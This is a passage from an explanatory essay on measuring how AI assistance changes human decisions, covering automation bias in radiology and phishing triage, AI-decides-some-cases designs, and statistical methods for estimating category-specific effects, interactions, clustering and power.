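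Showing radiologists the AI's estimates did not improve their assessments on average. The assessments improved when the AI gave a probability near zero and worsened when it gave one in the middle of the range, and these effects roughly cancelled. Seeing the estimates also moved the assessments closer to the AI's and slowed the radiologists by about 4 per cent. Access to clinical history, which the AI lacked, improved their assessments.

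More information shouldn't make a careful reasoner's decisions worse, so the radiologists must have been misusing the AI's advice. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model in which a radiologist's final judgement combines the evidence from the AI with the radiologist's own view, both measured as log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that the finding is present). Radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own view a weight of 0.88. Giving the AI too little weight would by itself only reduce the benefit. The harm came from treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own view, when both were based on the same image.

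For example, suppose a finding is present in 10 per cent of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 40 per cent. The AI, responding to the same shadow, gives 30 per cent. Because this is higher than the usual 10 per cent, it looks like evidence for the finding, and with the estimated weights the radiologist moves up to about 50 per cent. But if the AI's estimate is based only on the shadow, it gives the radiologist no new information, and the radiologist should have stayed at 40 per cent.

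### Which radiologists gained

In 2024, Yu and colleagues analysed how 140 of these radiologists performed on 15 chest findings. Years of experience, a specialism in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who benefited from AI, and accuracy without AI did not predict it reliably. They measured unaided skill on one set of patients and improvement on another, so unusually poor performance on the unaided cases could not make a radiologist look both weak and much improved by AI.

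Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists and added a second trait, calibration. A radiologist who is 95 per cent confident on average but right 90 per cent of the time has a calibration gap of five points. Radiologists who were less accurate alone gained more from AI than others with similar gaps, and those with smaller gaps gained more than others with similar accuracy. The second result is plausible because people who know when they are guessing can better judge when to take advice.

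The differences are small, though. A radiologist one standard deviation better calibrated than average gained about half a percentage point more, against an average gain of 0.52 points. The link with calibration was also unclear in two of the three experimental designs taken separately, and with two other ways of measuring it. A hospital could not sensibly use it to choose who gets the tool. (The average gain is a rise from 90.1 to 90.6 per cent, on a different measure of accuracy from the one on which Agarwal and colleagues found no clear improvement.)

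### Missed cancers and false prompts

In the radiology experiment, reported in *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used the AI's actual advice but chose cases to include many of its mistakes. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial program that marked suspicious areas. The program missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something harmless in another 14.

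| The program's mistake | Correct decisions without AI | Correct decisions with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed a cancer | 71% | 39% |
| Marked a harmless area | 21% | 39% |

Both rows give the median reader's results. When the program missed a cancer, readers caught barely half as many cancers as they had alone. When it marked something harmless, they did better than they had without it, so *H* was negative. Readers' eyes settled on the image slightly less often when the program had missed a cancer (0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47). On false prompts, each fixation was slightly shorter (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the researchers think readers gave the false prompts a quicker, more superficial look.

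A drop of about 6 per cent in how often readers' eyes settled seems too small to explain such a large rise in missed cancers. Some readers may have seen the lesion but dismissed it because the program had not marked it. Another problem is that everyone read without AI first. If readers recalled fewer women in the second round for any reason, they would miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, which is the pattern in the table. With ten readers and 14 cases of each kind, the size of the effect is uncertain. I would still take the risk of missed cancers seriously, since analysts in the phishing trial also did much worse on malicious emails that the AI had cleared.

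Taib and colleagues recommend that vendors set their programs to miss fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false prompts, but say this should be done without adding prompts. Doing both is hard with a given program, because it usually has to show more prompts to miss fewer cancers. Extra prompts may also slow readers down. In AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median reading took 25 seconds with no prompts and 34 seconds with four or more, although mammograms with many prompts are probably harder to read anyway.

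AI assistance looks better in studies with fewer planted or selected errors, as the formula would predict. In RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of them with cancer. With AI, they were more accurate overall and spent more time looking at real lesions, with no evidence of a change in reading time. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* reports a study in the journal *Radiology* in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. Neither result is much evidence of what happens when the AI misses a cancer.

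Explaining the AI's advice may reduce the harm from incorrect advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* covers an experiment in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, then with AI and a heatmap of the areas behind its recommendation. The researchers had secretly shifted 30 per cent of the AI's recommendations by one category. AuntMinnieEurope reports that with heatmaps, the share of altered cases that misled junior readers fell from 41.7 to 20 per cent, and about one in six still misled senior readers. But the heatmaps always came last, so the readers may have improved partly through practice.

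### Time on positive cases in a working hospital

Measures other than accuracy can also differ between positive and negative cases, as time did in the phishing trial. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied effects in ordinary hospital work. They used 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, read by 389 radiologists, from before and after a health system introduced an AI that flags likely clots.

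| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scans | 3.57 hours | 3.72 hours | +0.15 |
| Scans with a clot | 3.23 hours | 3.61 hours | +0.39 |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe speed as stable overall and suggest that radiologists took longer to review flagged scans. About one scan in ten showed a clot, so the times for the other nine must have risen by roughly seven minutes, while the times for scans with clots rose by 23 minutes. Because most scans were negative, the overall average barely reflects the larger increase.

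This evidence is much weaker than the phishing evidence, though the results look similar. The measured time ran from the doctor's order to the diagnosis, so it included the wait for the scanner and for a radiologist. Use of the AI was not randomised, and over the same period the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56 to 75 per cent and hospitals got busier. "Scans with a clot" also means scans on which the radiologist diagnosed one, a decision that the AI could have changed. The diagnosis rate stayed close to 10 per cent, which makes a large shift in the mix less likely, but the particular scans in each group could still differ.

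The same records show that radiologists agreed with the AI on 97 per cent of the scans it cleared and 84 per cent of those it flagged. They rejected 30 per cent of its flags in the first year and 12 per cent by the second. They may have learned that the flags were reliable, or they may have stopped questioning them. Agreement rates can't distinguish these explanations without an independent ground truth.

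### Showing advice on some cases and closing others

If people misuse advice in predictable places, a firm could show the advice only where it helps, or let the AI decide some cases alone. Interest in such designs grew partly from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined many experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains.

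A fact-checking experiment shows the same shortfall and tests a remedy. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid members of the public to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, without internet access, gave a probability that each statement was true. The researchers used a first round with 1,501 participants to estimate how accurate people are at each level of the AI's confidence. They used these estimates to predict the best arrangement, then tested five arrangements on new participants.

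| Who decides | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who always see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its advice | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its advice | 74.9% |

People with AI advice were more accurate than people without it, but they did not beat the AI alone because they trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29 per cent were true. The best arrangement let the AI decide whenever its probability was below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, and left the rest to people. When the AI gave a probability of 50 per cent, which is no better than a coin toss, people were right 62 per cent of the time. Showing them the AI's advice on the cases left to them added only 0.2 points to accuracy, which could easily be chance. It also raised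 the average time they spent per statement from about 16 seconds to 20, counting the statements the AI decided.

Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for chest X-rays by calculation. They estimated that either the AI or the radiologist should decide most cases alone, and that only a few should go to a radiologist with AI advice. They considered one finding at a time and did not test this arrangement with radiologists.

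People have less to add as AI models improve. The fact-checking researchers estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol with web search would be right on 86.4 per cent of statements by itself, and the best combination of AI and people on 86.7 per cent. People who saw its advice on every statement would be right on only 83.0 per cent. The last two figures are predictions that assume people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. When the researchers checked 20 of the model's apparent errors by hand, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the answer key.

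Letting the AI close cases is easier to justify in fact-checking than in cancer screening. The researchers counted both kinds of error equally, so it was reasonable to close a statement as false when it had a 30 per cent chance of being true. A hospital that closed scans with a 30 per cent chance of cancer would be reckless. The cut-off has to reflect how much harm a missed case does, and with a very low cut-off the AI may close too few cases to save much time.

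Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. Low-scoring mammograms went to one radiologist and the highest-scoring ones to two, with suspicious areas marked. Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI group and found more cancers. Cancers found between screening rounds, which include those that radiologists had missed, were no more common in the AI group.

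MASAI is better evidence of what happens to patients than the laboratory studies are, but it does not show that an AI can safely close cases on its own, because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. It also tested sending cases to different numbers of readers together with marking the images, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from each. A lone reader who knows that the software gave a low score is also in the situation where Taib and colleagues' readers did worst.

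People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, so cancers would still be easy to miss after software had removed many of the healthy mammograms. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports a calculation by Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology. If 0.4 per cent of women in a screening programme have cancer and software removes half of the mammograms, all of them healthy, the rate among the rest rises only to 0.8 per cent. Cancers are rarer still among the low-scoring mammograms.

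When the AI closes cases without human review, people also lose evidence that it has started to fail. Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna whom Hall quotes, warns that an update to the mammography machine or the AI can change the AI's performance without experienced readers noticing, and recommends regular tests on local cases. Having people check a random sample of closed cases would also help, but the sample must be large when misses are rare. If one closed case in a thousand is a miss, people would have to read a thousand on average to find one, and several thousand to notice that the rate had doubled.

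## Estimating a separate effect for each category

If researchers know how long each analyst spent on each email, they can estimate both category effects, and the difference between them, with one regression. A regression is an equation that predicts an outcome from other variables, and software picks the coefficients that bring its predictions closest to the data. Let T be 1 for an email handled with AI assistance and 0 for one handled without it, and let M be 1 for a malicious email and 0 for a harmless one. The equation is

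time = b₀ + b₁T + b₂M + b₃(T × M).

The product T × M equals 1 only for malicious emails handled with AI. With the phishing trial's rounded means, in minutes per email, the fitted equation is

time = 2.4 − 0.6T − 0.5M + 1.5(T × M).

| | Without AI (T = 0) | With AI (T = 1) | Effect of AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless (M = 0) | 2.4 | 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8 | −0.6 |
| Malicious (M = 1) | 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9 | 2.4 − 0.6 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.8 | +0.9 |

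The control group's time on harmless emails is b₀, and b₂ is how much less time that group spent on malicious ones. The effect of AI on harmless emails is b₁, and its effect on malicious emails is b₁ + b₃. The interaction, b₃, is the 1.5-minute gap between the two effects.

A regression without the product term estimates a single effect of AI for all emails. If one-fifth of the emails are malicious, the estimate would be 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.3 minutes, even though the effect is 0.9 minutes for malicious emails and −0.6 minutes for the others.

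### Which effect the coefficient on T measures

Software prints b₁ next to the name of the treatment, so readers easily mistake it for the overall effect. It is the effect when M is zero, and the researcher decides what zero means. If the researcher subtracts the mean of M, which is 0.2 in these queues, the same data give

time = 2.3 − 0.3T − 0.5(M − 0.2) + 1.5 × T × (M − 0.2).

The coefficient on T is now b₁ + b₃ × 0.2 = −0.3, the average effect over the queue. Statisticians call this *centring*. Other choices give other numbers:

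| How the researcher codes the category | Coefficient on T | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless 0, malicious 1 | −0.6 | Effect on harmless emails |
| Malicious 0, harmless 1 | +0.9 | Effect on malicious emails |
| Centred at 20% malicious | −0.3 | Average effect in the trial's queues |
| Centred at 11.8% malicious | −0.4 | Average effect in the original pool of 93 emails |
| Harmless −0.5, malicious +0.5 | +0.15 | Average effect if half of all emails were malicious |

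The size of the interaction is 1.5 minutes in every row, and all five equations make identical predictions. Andrew Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) uses the last coding because its examples are groups of about equal size, such as men and women. Using that coding for phishing reports without adjustment would make an average saving look like an average loss.

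A reader's comment under Gelman's post describes a published example of the mistake. A 2010 study of hospitals coded small hospitals as 0 and large ones as 1. The coefficient on leadership for safety was typically about +1 and its interaction with hospital size about −1, so leadership was associated with learning from safety incidents in small hospitals but not in large ones. According to the comment, the researchers read the +1 as a general effect and concluded that leadership matters everywhere, but more in small hospitals.

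### More categories, and other units

With three categories, the regression needs two category variables and two products. The earlier invented support example had common problems (20 minutes by hand), moderately rare ones (40) and very rare ones (60), on which AI saved 8, 22 and 14 minutes. If R marks moderately rare problems and V very rare ones, the equation is

time = 20 − 8T + 20R + 40V − 14(T × R) − 6(T × V).

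Each interaction compares one category with common problems, the reference category. The equation doesn't directly show the 8-minute gap between moderately rare and very rare problems, which is the difference between −14 and −6. To test that gap, a researcher has to request the comparison in the software or choose a different reference category. The equation can instead give every category its own starting time and its own AI effect, which shows the three effects, −8, −22 and −14, directly. Adding categories also adds tests, which makes it more likely that at least one will be significant by chance.

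Whether a regression shows an interaction can depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose AI cuts a 10-minute task to 8 minutes and a 40-minute task to 32. It saves six more minutes on the long task, so a regression on minutes shows an interaction. But it saves 20 per cent of the time on both, so a regression on the logarithm of time, which measures proportional changes, shows none. When AI speeds up one category and slows down another, as in the phishing trial, the effects differ in both minutes and percentages.

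### Testing whether two effects differ

Bono reported a p-value of 0.006 for the slowdown on malicious emails and 0.126 for the speed-up on harmless ones. These two p-values alone don't show that AI affects one kind of email and not the other. Gelman and Stern (2006) explain why in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*.

*It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, a 2019 blog post by Gelman, describes two identical experiments with p-values of 0.005, which most researchers would call strong evidence, and 0.2, which most would ignore. The first estimate is 2.8 standard errors from zero and the second is 1.3, so they are 1.5 standard errors apart. Because both estimates contain chance error, the standard error of their difference is √2, or about 1.4, times that of either estimate. The difference is therefore only about 1.1 of its own standard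 errors from zero. This gives a p-value of roughly 0.28, so the two experiments are quite compatible with the same true effect.

Researchers often compare the significance levels of two effects when they should test the difference between them. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (2011) reviewed 513 articles in five leading journals. Among those that needed to compare two effects, 78 tested the difference and 79 compared significance levels.

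The correct test asks whether b₃ could plausibly be zero. Its standard error depends on the standard errors of both category effects and on their covariance, which measures how far their chance errors move together:

(standard error of b₃)² = (SE on malicious)² + (SE on harmless)² − 2 × covariance.

Bono did not publish this test, but the published figures are enough to approximate it. A p-value of 0.006 means the estimate is about 2.75 standard errors from zero, so the standard error of the 0.9-minute slowdown is about 0.33. The same calculation gives about 0.39 for the 0.6-minute saving. If the errors in the two estimates were uncorrelated, b₃ would have a standard error of about 0.51 and a p-value near 0.003. They are probably positively correlated, because an unusually slow analyst is slow on both kinds of email, and that would make both the standard error and the p-value smaller. Even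 in the worst case, where the errors always move in opposite directions, the standard error would be 0.72 and the p-value about 0.04.

The difference between the two effects is therefore better established than the saving on harmless emails, which could be zero. When two effects have opposite signs, the difference between them can be statistically significant even if neither effect is. These calculations use Bono's standard errors, and standard errors can be wrong in two common ways.

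### Many tasks from one worker

The trial's aware and control groups produced 108 × 25 = 2,700 timings, but the trial randomized the 108 analysts, not individual emails. Some analysts are slow at everything. If chance puts several of them in the aware group, all 25 emails from each of them make work with the AI look slower. A formula that treats the 2,700 timings as independent ignores this and gives a standard error that is too small.

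The size of the naive standard error's underestimate depends on ρ, the correlation between two timings by the same analyst. With *m* emails per analyst, the true variance of the average effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times the naive one. If *m* is 25 and ρ is 0.2, this factor is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8. The correct standard error is then 2.4 times the naive one, and the 2,700 timings give about as much precision as 470 independent ones.

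*Clustered* standard errors account for correlation between the same analyst's errors by adding up each analyst's errors before squaring them. If the equation underpredicts an analyst's time by one minute on each of ten emails, squaring the errors separately and then adding them gives 10, while adding them first gives 10² = 100. If an analyst's errors cancel out, that analyst adds almost nothing to the total.

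Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) show in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the decision to cluster depends on how a study drew its sample and assigned the treatment. If a study assigned whole workers to AI or no AI, it needs to cluster by worker. Contrary to what many researchers assume, correlation between outcomes within a group is not enough reason to cluster, and clustering unnecessarily can make standard errors too large.

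Unnecessary clustering can make an estimate look much less certain than it is. Abadie and colleagues estimated the link between college attendance and earnings for 2.6 million Americans. The standard error was 0.0012 without clustering, 0.0269 with the usual clustering by state, and 0.0035 with a method they designed for such cases. The usual clustered standard error was almost eight times too large.

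METR's first developer trial assigned AI use by task rather than by programmer, so the assignment alone gives no reason to cluster standard errors by programmer. But the trial had only 16 programmers, and if AI helps some programmers and hinders others, a different 16 would have produced a different average. Estimating the effect for programmers in general therefore requires clustering, though estimating it for those 16 does not. Abadie and colleagues point out that researchers can't decide whether to cluster from the data alone, because the answer depends on how many programmers they left out. Clustered standard errors are also an approximation that works best with many clusters, and 16 is a small number.

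A simpler way to estimate the interaction is to subtract each analyst's mean time on harmless emails in the phishing trial from their mean time on malicious ones, then compare these differences between the aware and control groups. This gives the same b₃, with a standard error based on 108 independent differences, one per analyst. The subtraction cancels each analyst's general speed. Treating the 2,700 timings as independent can therefore make the average effect look more certain than it is and the interaction look less certain.

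### A few cases shown to everyone

Clustering by analyst accounts for the choice of analysts but not the choice of emails, and the phishing trial had only 11 malicious emails. Suppose the AI's effect varies between malicious emails with a standard deviation of one minute. The average over 11 emails then estimates the effect on malicious emails in general with a standard error of 1 ÷ √11, or about 0.3 minutes, which is a third of the estimated slowdown.

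Psychologists have the same problem when they show many people the same few faces or words. In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) call people and cases *random factors*, meaning that each is a sample from a larger population. Ignoring either factor produces too many false positives, and they suspect this explains many findings that other researchers failed to reproduce.

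Judd and colleagues also show that a small set of cases limits an experiment's *power*, its chance of producing a statistically significant result when there is a real effect. Suppose the average answers for two categories of case differ by half a standard deviation, and differences between cases of the same category account for 30 per cent of the variation in answers. By their formula, an experiment with eight cases in total has at most about a 20 per cent chance of detecting the difference, however many people take part. With 32 cases, the limit is about 70 per cent. In an AI trial where both groups see the same cases, only variation in the AI's effect from case to case creates this limit, because each case's difficulty affects both groups equally.

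The remedy that Judd and colleagues recommend, set out earlier in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), is a *mixed model*. It estimates the four coefficients along with the variation between people and between cases. For the phishing trial, the instruction in R, a statistical programming language, would be

`time ~ T*M + (M | analyst) + (T | email)`

The first term stands for the whole interacted regression. The second lets speed and the gap between malicious and harmless emails vary by analyst. The third lets the typical time and the AI effect vary by email.

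No statistical model can estimate how much an effect varies within a category that contains only one task. In the BCG experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 373 consultants did the brand task, which is enough to show that GPT-4 made them worse at it. But one task isn't enough to estimate how much the harm varies across tasks that GPT-4 gets wrong. METR's pilot has the same limit because it used a single script.

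### How large a sample the interaction needs

An experiment large enough to detect an average effect is often far too small to detect an interaction. Gelman's 2018 post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, derives that figure from the standard errors.

Suppose *N* workers each do one task, half of them with AI, and half the tasks in each group belong to each of two categories. Times within each group have a standard deviation of σ. The variance of a mean is σ² divided by the number of observations in it. The average effect is the difference between two means of *N*/2 observations each, so its variance is

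σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2) = 4σ²/*N*, and its standard error is 2σ/√*N*.

The interaction combines four means of *N*/4 observations each, so its variance is

4 × σ²/(*N*/4) = 16σ²/*N*, and its standard error is 4σ/√*N*.

The interaction therefore has twice the standard error of the average effect. If it is also half the size of the average effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so researchers need 4² = 16 times as many workers to detect the interaction as reliably as the average effect.

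Researchers often aim for 80 per cent power, which requires a true effect 2.8 standard errors from zero. If the average effect is 2.8 with a standard error of 1, a difference in effect between two categories that is half as large is 1.4 with a standard error of 2. That is 0.7 standard errors from zero, which gives the experiment about a 10 per cent chance of finding the difference significant. When the estimate is significant, it is on average more than three times the true value, because only a large chance error could have made it significant. A researcher who designs a trial around the average effect will therefore miss most differences between categories and exaggerate the ones they find.

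The factor of 16 depends on the assumption that the interaction is half the size of the average effect. In general, if the interaction is *r* times the average effect, the factor is 4/*r*². The first three rows below use Gelman's numbers, interpreted as minutes saved.

| Saving in category A | Saving in category B | Average saving | Interaction | Sample needed for the interaction, relative to the average |
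| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | The same |
| 30 | −10 | 10 | 40 | A quarter |

When AI speeds up one category and slows down the other, the average effect is small and the interaction is large, so the interaction is easier to detect. This is why the phishing trial showed a fairly clear interaction but an overall saving with a p-value of 0.471. Most AI tools probably help with both categories to different degrees, and in that case the first two rows are the better guide.

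Some researchers first show that an effect exists in one category, then run a second experiment to show that it disappears in another. A post on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calculates how many people the second experiment needs. It needs at least twice as many people per group as the first, and it has four groups instead of two, so if the first had 100 people, the second needs at least 400. If the effect shrinks by 70 per cent instead of disappearing, the second needs 800. If the effect reverses, the second may need only 30 to 50 per cent more people per group than the first.

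The derivation also assumes that the categories are equally common. If a share *s* of the tasks is in one category, the variance of the interaction is proportional to 1/[*s*(1 − *s*)]. If 11.8 per cent of the emails are malicious, an experiment needs about 2.4 times as many emails as it would with an even split. Bono raised the share to 20 per cent, which reduces this to about 1.6 times. Researchers can oversample the rarer category like this without distorting the category effects, provided they restore the real task mix when they calculate an overall effect and the unusual mix does not change how people work.

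### Having every worker do both categories

Researchers can avoid much of the cost by giving each worker tasks from both categories. Let *s* now be the standard deviation of workers' average times, and ρ the correlation between a worker's average time in one category and in the other. If each worker sees one category, the variance of the interaction is 16*s*²/*N*, as before. If each worker does both, the researcher takes the difference between each worker's two averages, which has a variance of 2*s*²(1 − ρ). Comparing these differences between two groups of *N*/2 workers gives a variance of

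2*s*²(1 − ρ) × 4/*N* = 8*s*²(1 − ρ)/*N*.

This is (1 − ρ)/2 times the original variance. If ρ is 0.5, the experiment needs a quarter as many workers, which reduces the factor of 16 to 4. If ρ is 0.8, it needs a tenth as many, which reduces the factor to 1.6. The division by 2 comes from collecting twice as much data from each worker, and the factor 1 − ρ comes from removing differences in general speed between workers. Judd and colleagues derive the same 1 − ρ for experiments in which each person works under both conditions.

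The phishing trial had every analyst handle both kinds of email. Bono could also have randomly shown or hidden the AI's verdict on each email, which would have removed differences between analysts from the estimated average effect too. But seeing useful verdicts on earlier emails may change how an analyst approaches a later one, even if its verdict is hidden.

### Order effects in a trial of code-scanner explanations

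In a *crossover* experiment, each person works under both conditions, and the order varies between people. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) used this design in its main experiment. A code scanner lists possible security flaws in a program, many of which are false alarms, and the researchers' tool uses a language model to explain each warning. Twenty-four people used both its original version and a redesigned one that reads more of the program's code before explaining. Each person had 15 minutes with each version and a different set of five warnings for each. The researchers varied which version came first and which set of warnings went with it.

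In an earlier trial, 20 people judged warnings with AI explanations and with an ordinary scanner's messages. Ten used the AI explanations first and ten used them second.

| | Share correct in first half | Share correct in second half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Started with AI explanations | 0.52 (AI) | 0.56 (no AI) |
| Started without them | 0.24 (no AI) | 0.30 (AI) |

If the trial had stopped halfway, AI would have appeared to double accuracy. But the effect of AI within each group was small, −0.04 in one and +0.06 in the other, for an average of +0.01. Both groups did slightly better in the second half, by an average of 0.05, as would be expected from practice.

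Johnson and colleagues conclude that order mattered more than the tool. But practice can't explain why the first group did so much better throughout. Its ten members may have been more skilled, or starting with AI explanations may have taught them something they could still use afterwards. If the second explanation is right, the crossover hides a benefit of AI, because the benefit carried over into the half without it. Twenty people are too few to tell which explanation is right.

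In the main experiment, people were right about 46 per cent of warnings with the old version and 53 per cent with the new one (p = 0.59), and typically took 5.1 and 4.7 minutes per warning (p = 0.21). Johnson and colleagues rightly call both results "uninformative" instead of saying that the versions perform equally well. The p-value for accuracy implies, very roughly, that the new version could be anywhere from 18 percentage points worse to 32 points better. Participants made only 124 of the 240 possible decisions, usually two or three per version. Accuracy also differed by 23 points between the two sets of warnings, about three times the difference between the versions.

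The first warning in each block took 1.8 times as long as the later ones. The median time fell from 5.1 minutes on the first to 3.7, 2.5 and 1.2 on the next three. These figures exaggerate how quickly people improve, because only the fastest participants reached the fourth warning. Since about half the participants started with each version, the slow starts should affect both about equally, but the slow starts still leave little data on how people work once they have settled in.

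The phishing trial had no such protection, because the order of the emails differed between the aware and control groups. Suppose every analyst takes a minute longer on each of the first five emails than on later ones, with or without AI. The aware group saw four of the five malicious emails in those positions, which adds an average of 0.8 minutes to malicious emails and 0.05 minutes to harmless ones. The control group saw the emails in random order, which adds an average of 0.2 minutes to both types. Order alone would then make the aware group 0.6 minutes slower on malicious emails and 0.15 minutes faster on harmless ones, producing an interaction of 0.75 minutes, half of the 1.5 observed.

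A significant b₃ can't rule this out, because the test only addresses chance. Running the same regression with the blind group in place of the control group would remove the difference in order.

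## Combining category effects into one overall effect

A manager deciding whether to buy an AI tool usually wants one figure for all the work it will touch. The category effects supply that figure once the manager has decided how much each category counts:

overall effect = *w*₁ × (effect in category 1) + *w*₂ × (effect in category 2) + …,

where the weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on add up to 1.

For the phishing trial, the rounded times in the previous section gave effects of +0.9 minutes on malicious emails and −0.6 on harmless ones. The percentages and queue total that Bono published give more precise values of about +1.0 and −0.57. A fifth of the emails in each queue were malicious, so the overall effect was 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × (−0.57) = −0.26 minutes per email. Over 25 emails, this adds up to the 6.4 minutes saved.

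### Choosing the weights

Bono chose the 20 per cent share of malicious emails for the sake of the experiment. Other weights answer other questions:

| Weights | Weight on malicious emails | Applied to | Overall effect of AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares in the trial's queues | 20% | Minutes per email | −0.26 minutes |
| Shares in the original pool of 93 emails | 12% | Minutes per email | −0.38 minutes |
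| Shares of working time without AI | 16.5% | Percentage change in time | −11% |
| Share × points in Bono's scoring | 50% | Share of correct answers | +9 points |

Percentage effects on time should be weighted by each category's share of the control group's time. Malicious emails took 9.5 of the control group's 57.5 minutes, so the 52.9 per cent slowdown on them applies to 16.5 per cent of the total. Combining it with the 23.6 per cent speedup on the other emails gives 0.165 × 52.9 − 0.835 × 23.6 = −11.0 per cent, which matches the change in total time. Weighting by the number of emails instead gives −8.3 per cent, which does not.

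Effects on accuracy need to be weighted by value, because a missed attack usually costs far more than a false alarm. Effects on time don't, since a minute of an analyst's time costs the same whichever email it goes on. In the trial's queues, analysts with AI were right about harmless emails 20 percentage points more often than analysts without it, and about malicious emails 1 point less often. Bono's scoring gave a malicious email four times the points of a harmless one, and harmless emails were four times as common, so the two kinds count equally overall and the gain is about 9 points. If a company thinks a missed attack costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, malicious emails get 96 per cent of the weight and the gain disappears. That result depends almost entirely on the 1-point loss, which could easily be due to chance.

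Researchers also have to decide whether to average over workers or over tasks. Suppose one support agent handles 60 chats a day and saves a minute on each, while another handles 20 and loses a minute on each. The average effect per agent is zero, but the average chat is half a minute shorter. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) calls the first kind of average the equally weighted average effect and the second the size-weighted average effect. The two were the same in the phishing trial because every analyst had 25 emails.

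When people already use AI on some tasks, a firm may want the average effect on those tasks, to judge whether the tool has been worthwhile, or the average effect on the remaining tasks, to decide whether to extend it. These two averages can differ a lot. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, estimated how remote work affects pay, using 35,618 LinkedIn job postings. The estimated pay premium was about 0.14 log points (roughly 15 per cent) for the jobs that were remote, and about 0.21 (roughly 23 per cent) for the other jobs if they had been remote.

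The weights can come from outside the experiment. *Optimal Treatment Allocations Accounting for Population Differences* (2025) gives the example of a medical trial in which researchers combine subgroup effects using population shares from a census or a disease registry. A company could likewise use its records of reported emails, but only if somebody has established which emails were actually malicious. Analysts in the control group caught 82 per cent of malicious emails and wrongly flagged about 36 per cent of harmless ones. If 11.8 per cent of emails are malicious, those analysts would flag 0.118 × 0.82 + 0.882 × 0.36 = 41 per cent of all emails. A manager who used that figure as the malicious share would calculate that AI slows the work down slightly.

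### The break-even mix

With effects of +1.0 and −0.57 minutes, the overall effect changes sign as malicious emails become more common:

| Malicious share | From malicious emails | From harmless emails | Overall, minutes per email |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | +0.12 | −0.50 | −0.38 |
| 20% | +0.20 | −0.46 | −0.26 |
| 36% | +0.36 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 50% | +0.50 | −0.29 | +0.22 |

The break-even share of malicious emails is the saving on a harmless email divided by the gap between the two effects, or 0.57 ÷ 1.57 = 36 per cent. With the rounded effects, 0.9 and −0.6, it is 40 per cent. About 12 per cent of Microsoft's reported emails are malicious, which is well below either figure. In a queue that contains only the emails an AI has flagged, the malicious share is well above break-even, so under the closing rule the AI's advice probably adds time to each email that an analyst still reads.

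### Whether the effects stay the same when the mix changes

Reweighting assumes that AI has the same effect on a malicious email whether such emails are common or rare. Bono's paper states this assumption, which requires only that the share of malicious emails doesn't "dramatically affect" the control group's expectations. Bono thinks a 20 per cent share should not do this.

People behave differently when targets are rare. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had participants handle 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, with attacks making up 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the emails. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1 per cent.

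The effect also appears among specialists. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. They spread these over nine months, so that only about 1 per cent of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. Unlike the clinic work, the session was obviously a test, but radiologists seem unlikely to try harder in a test than with patients.

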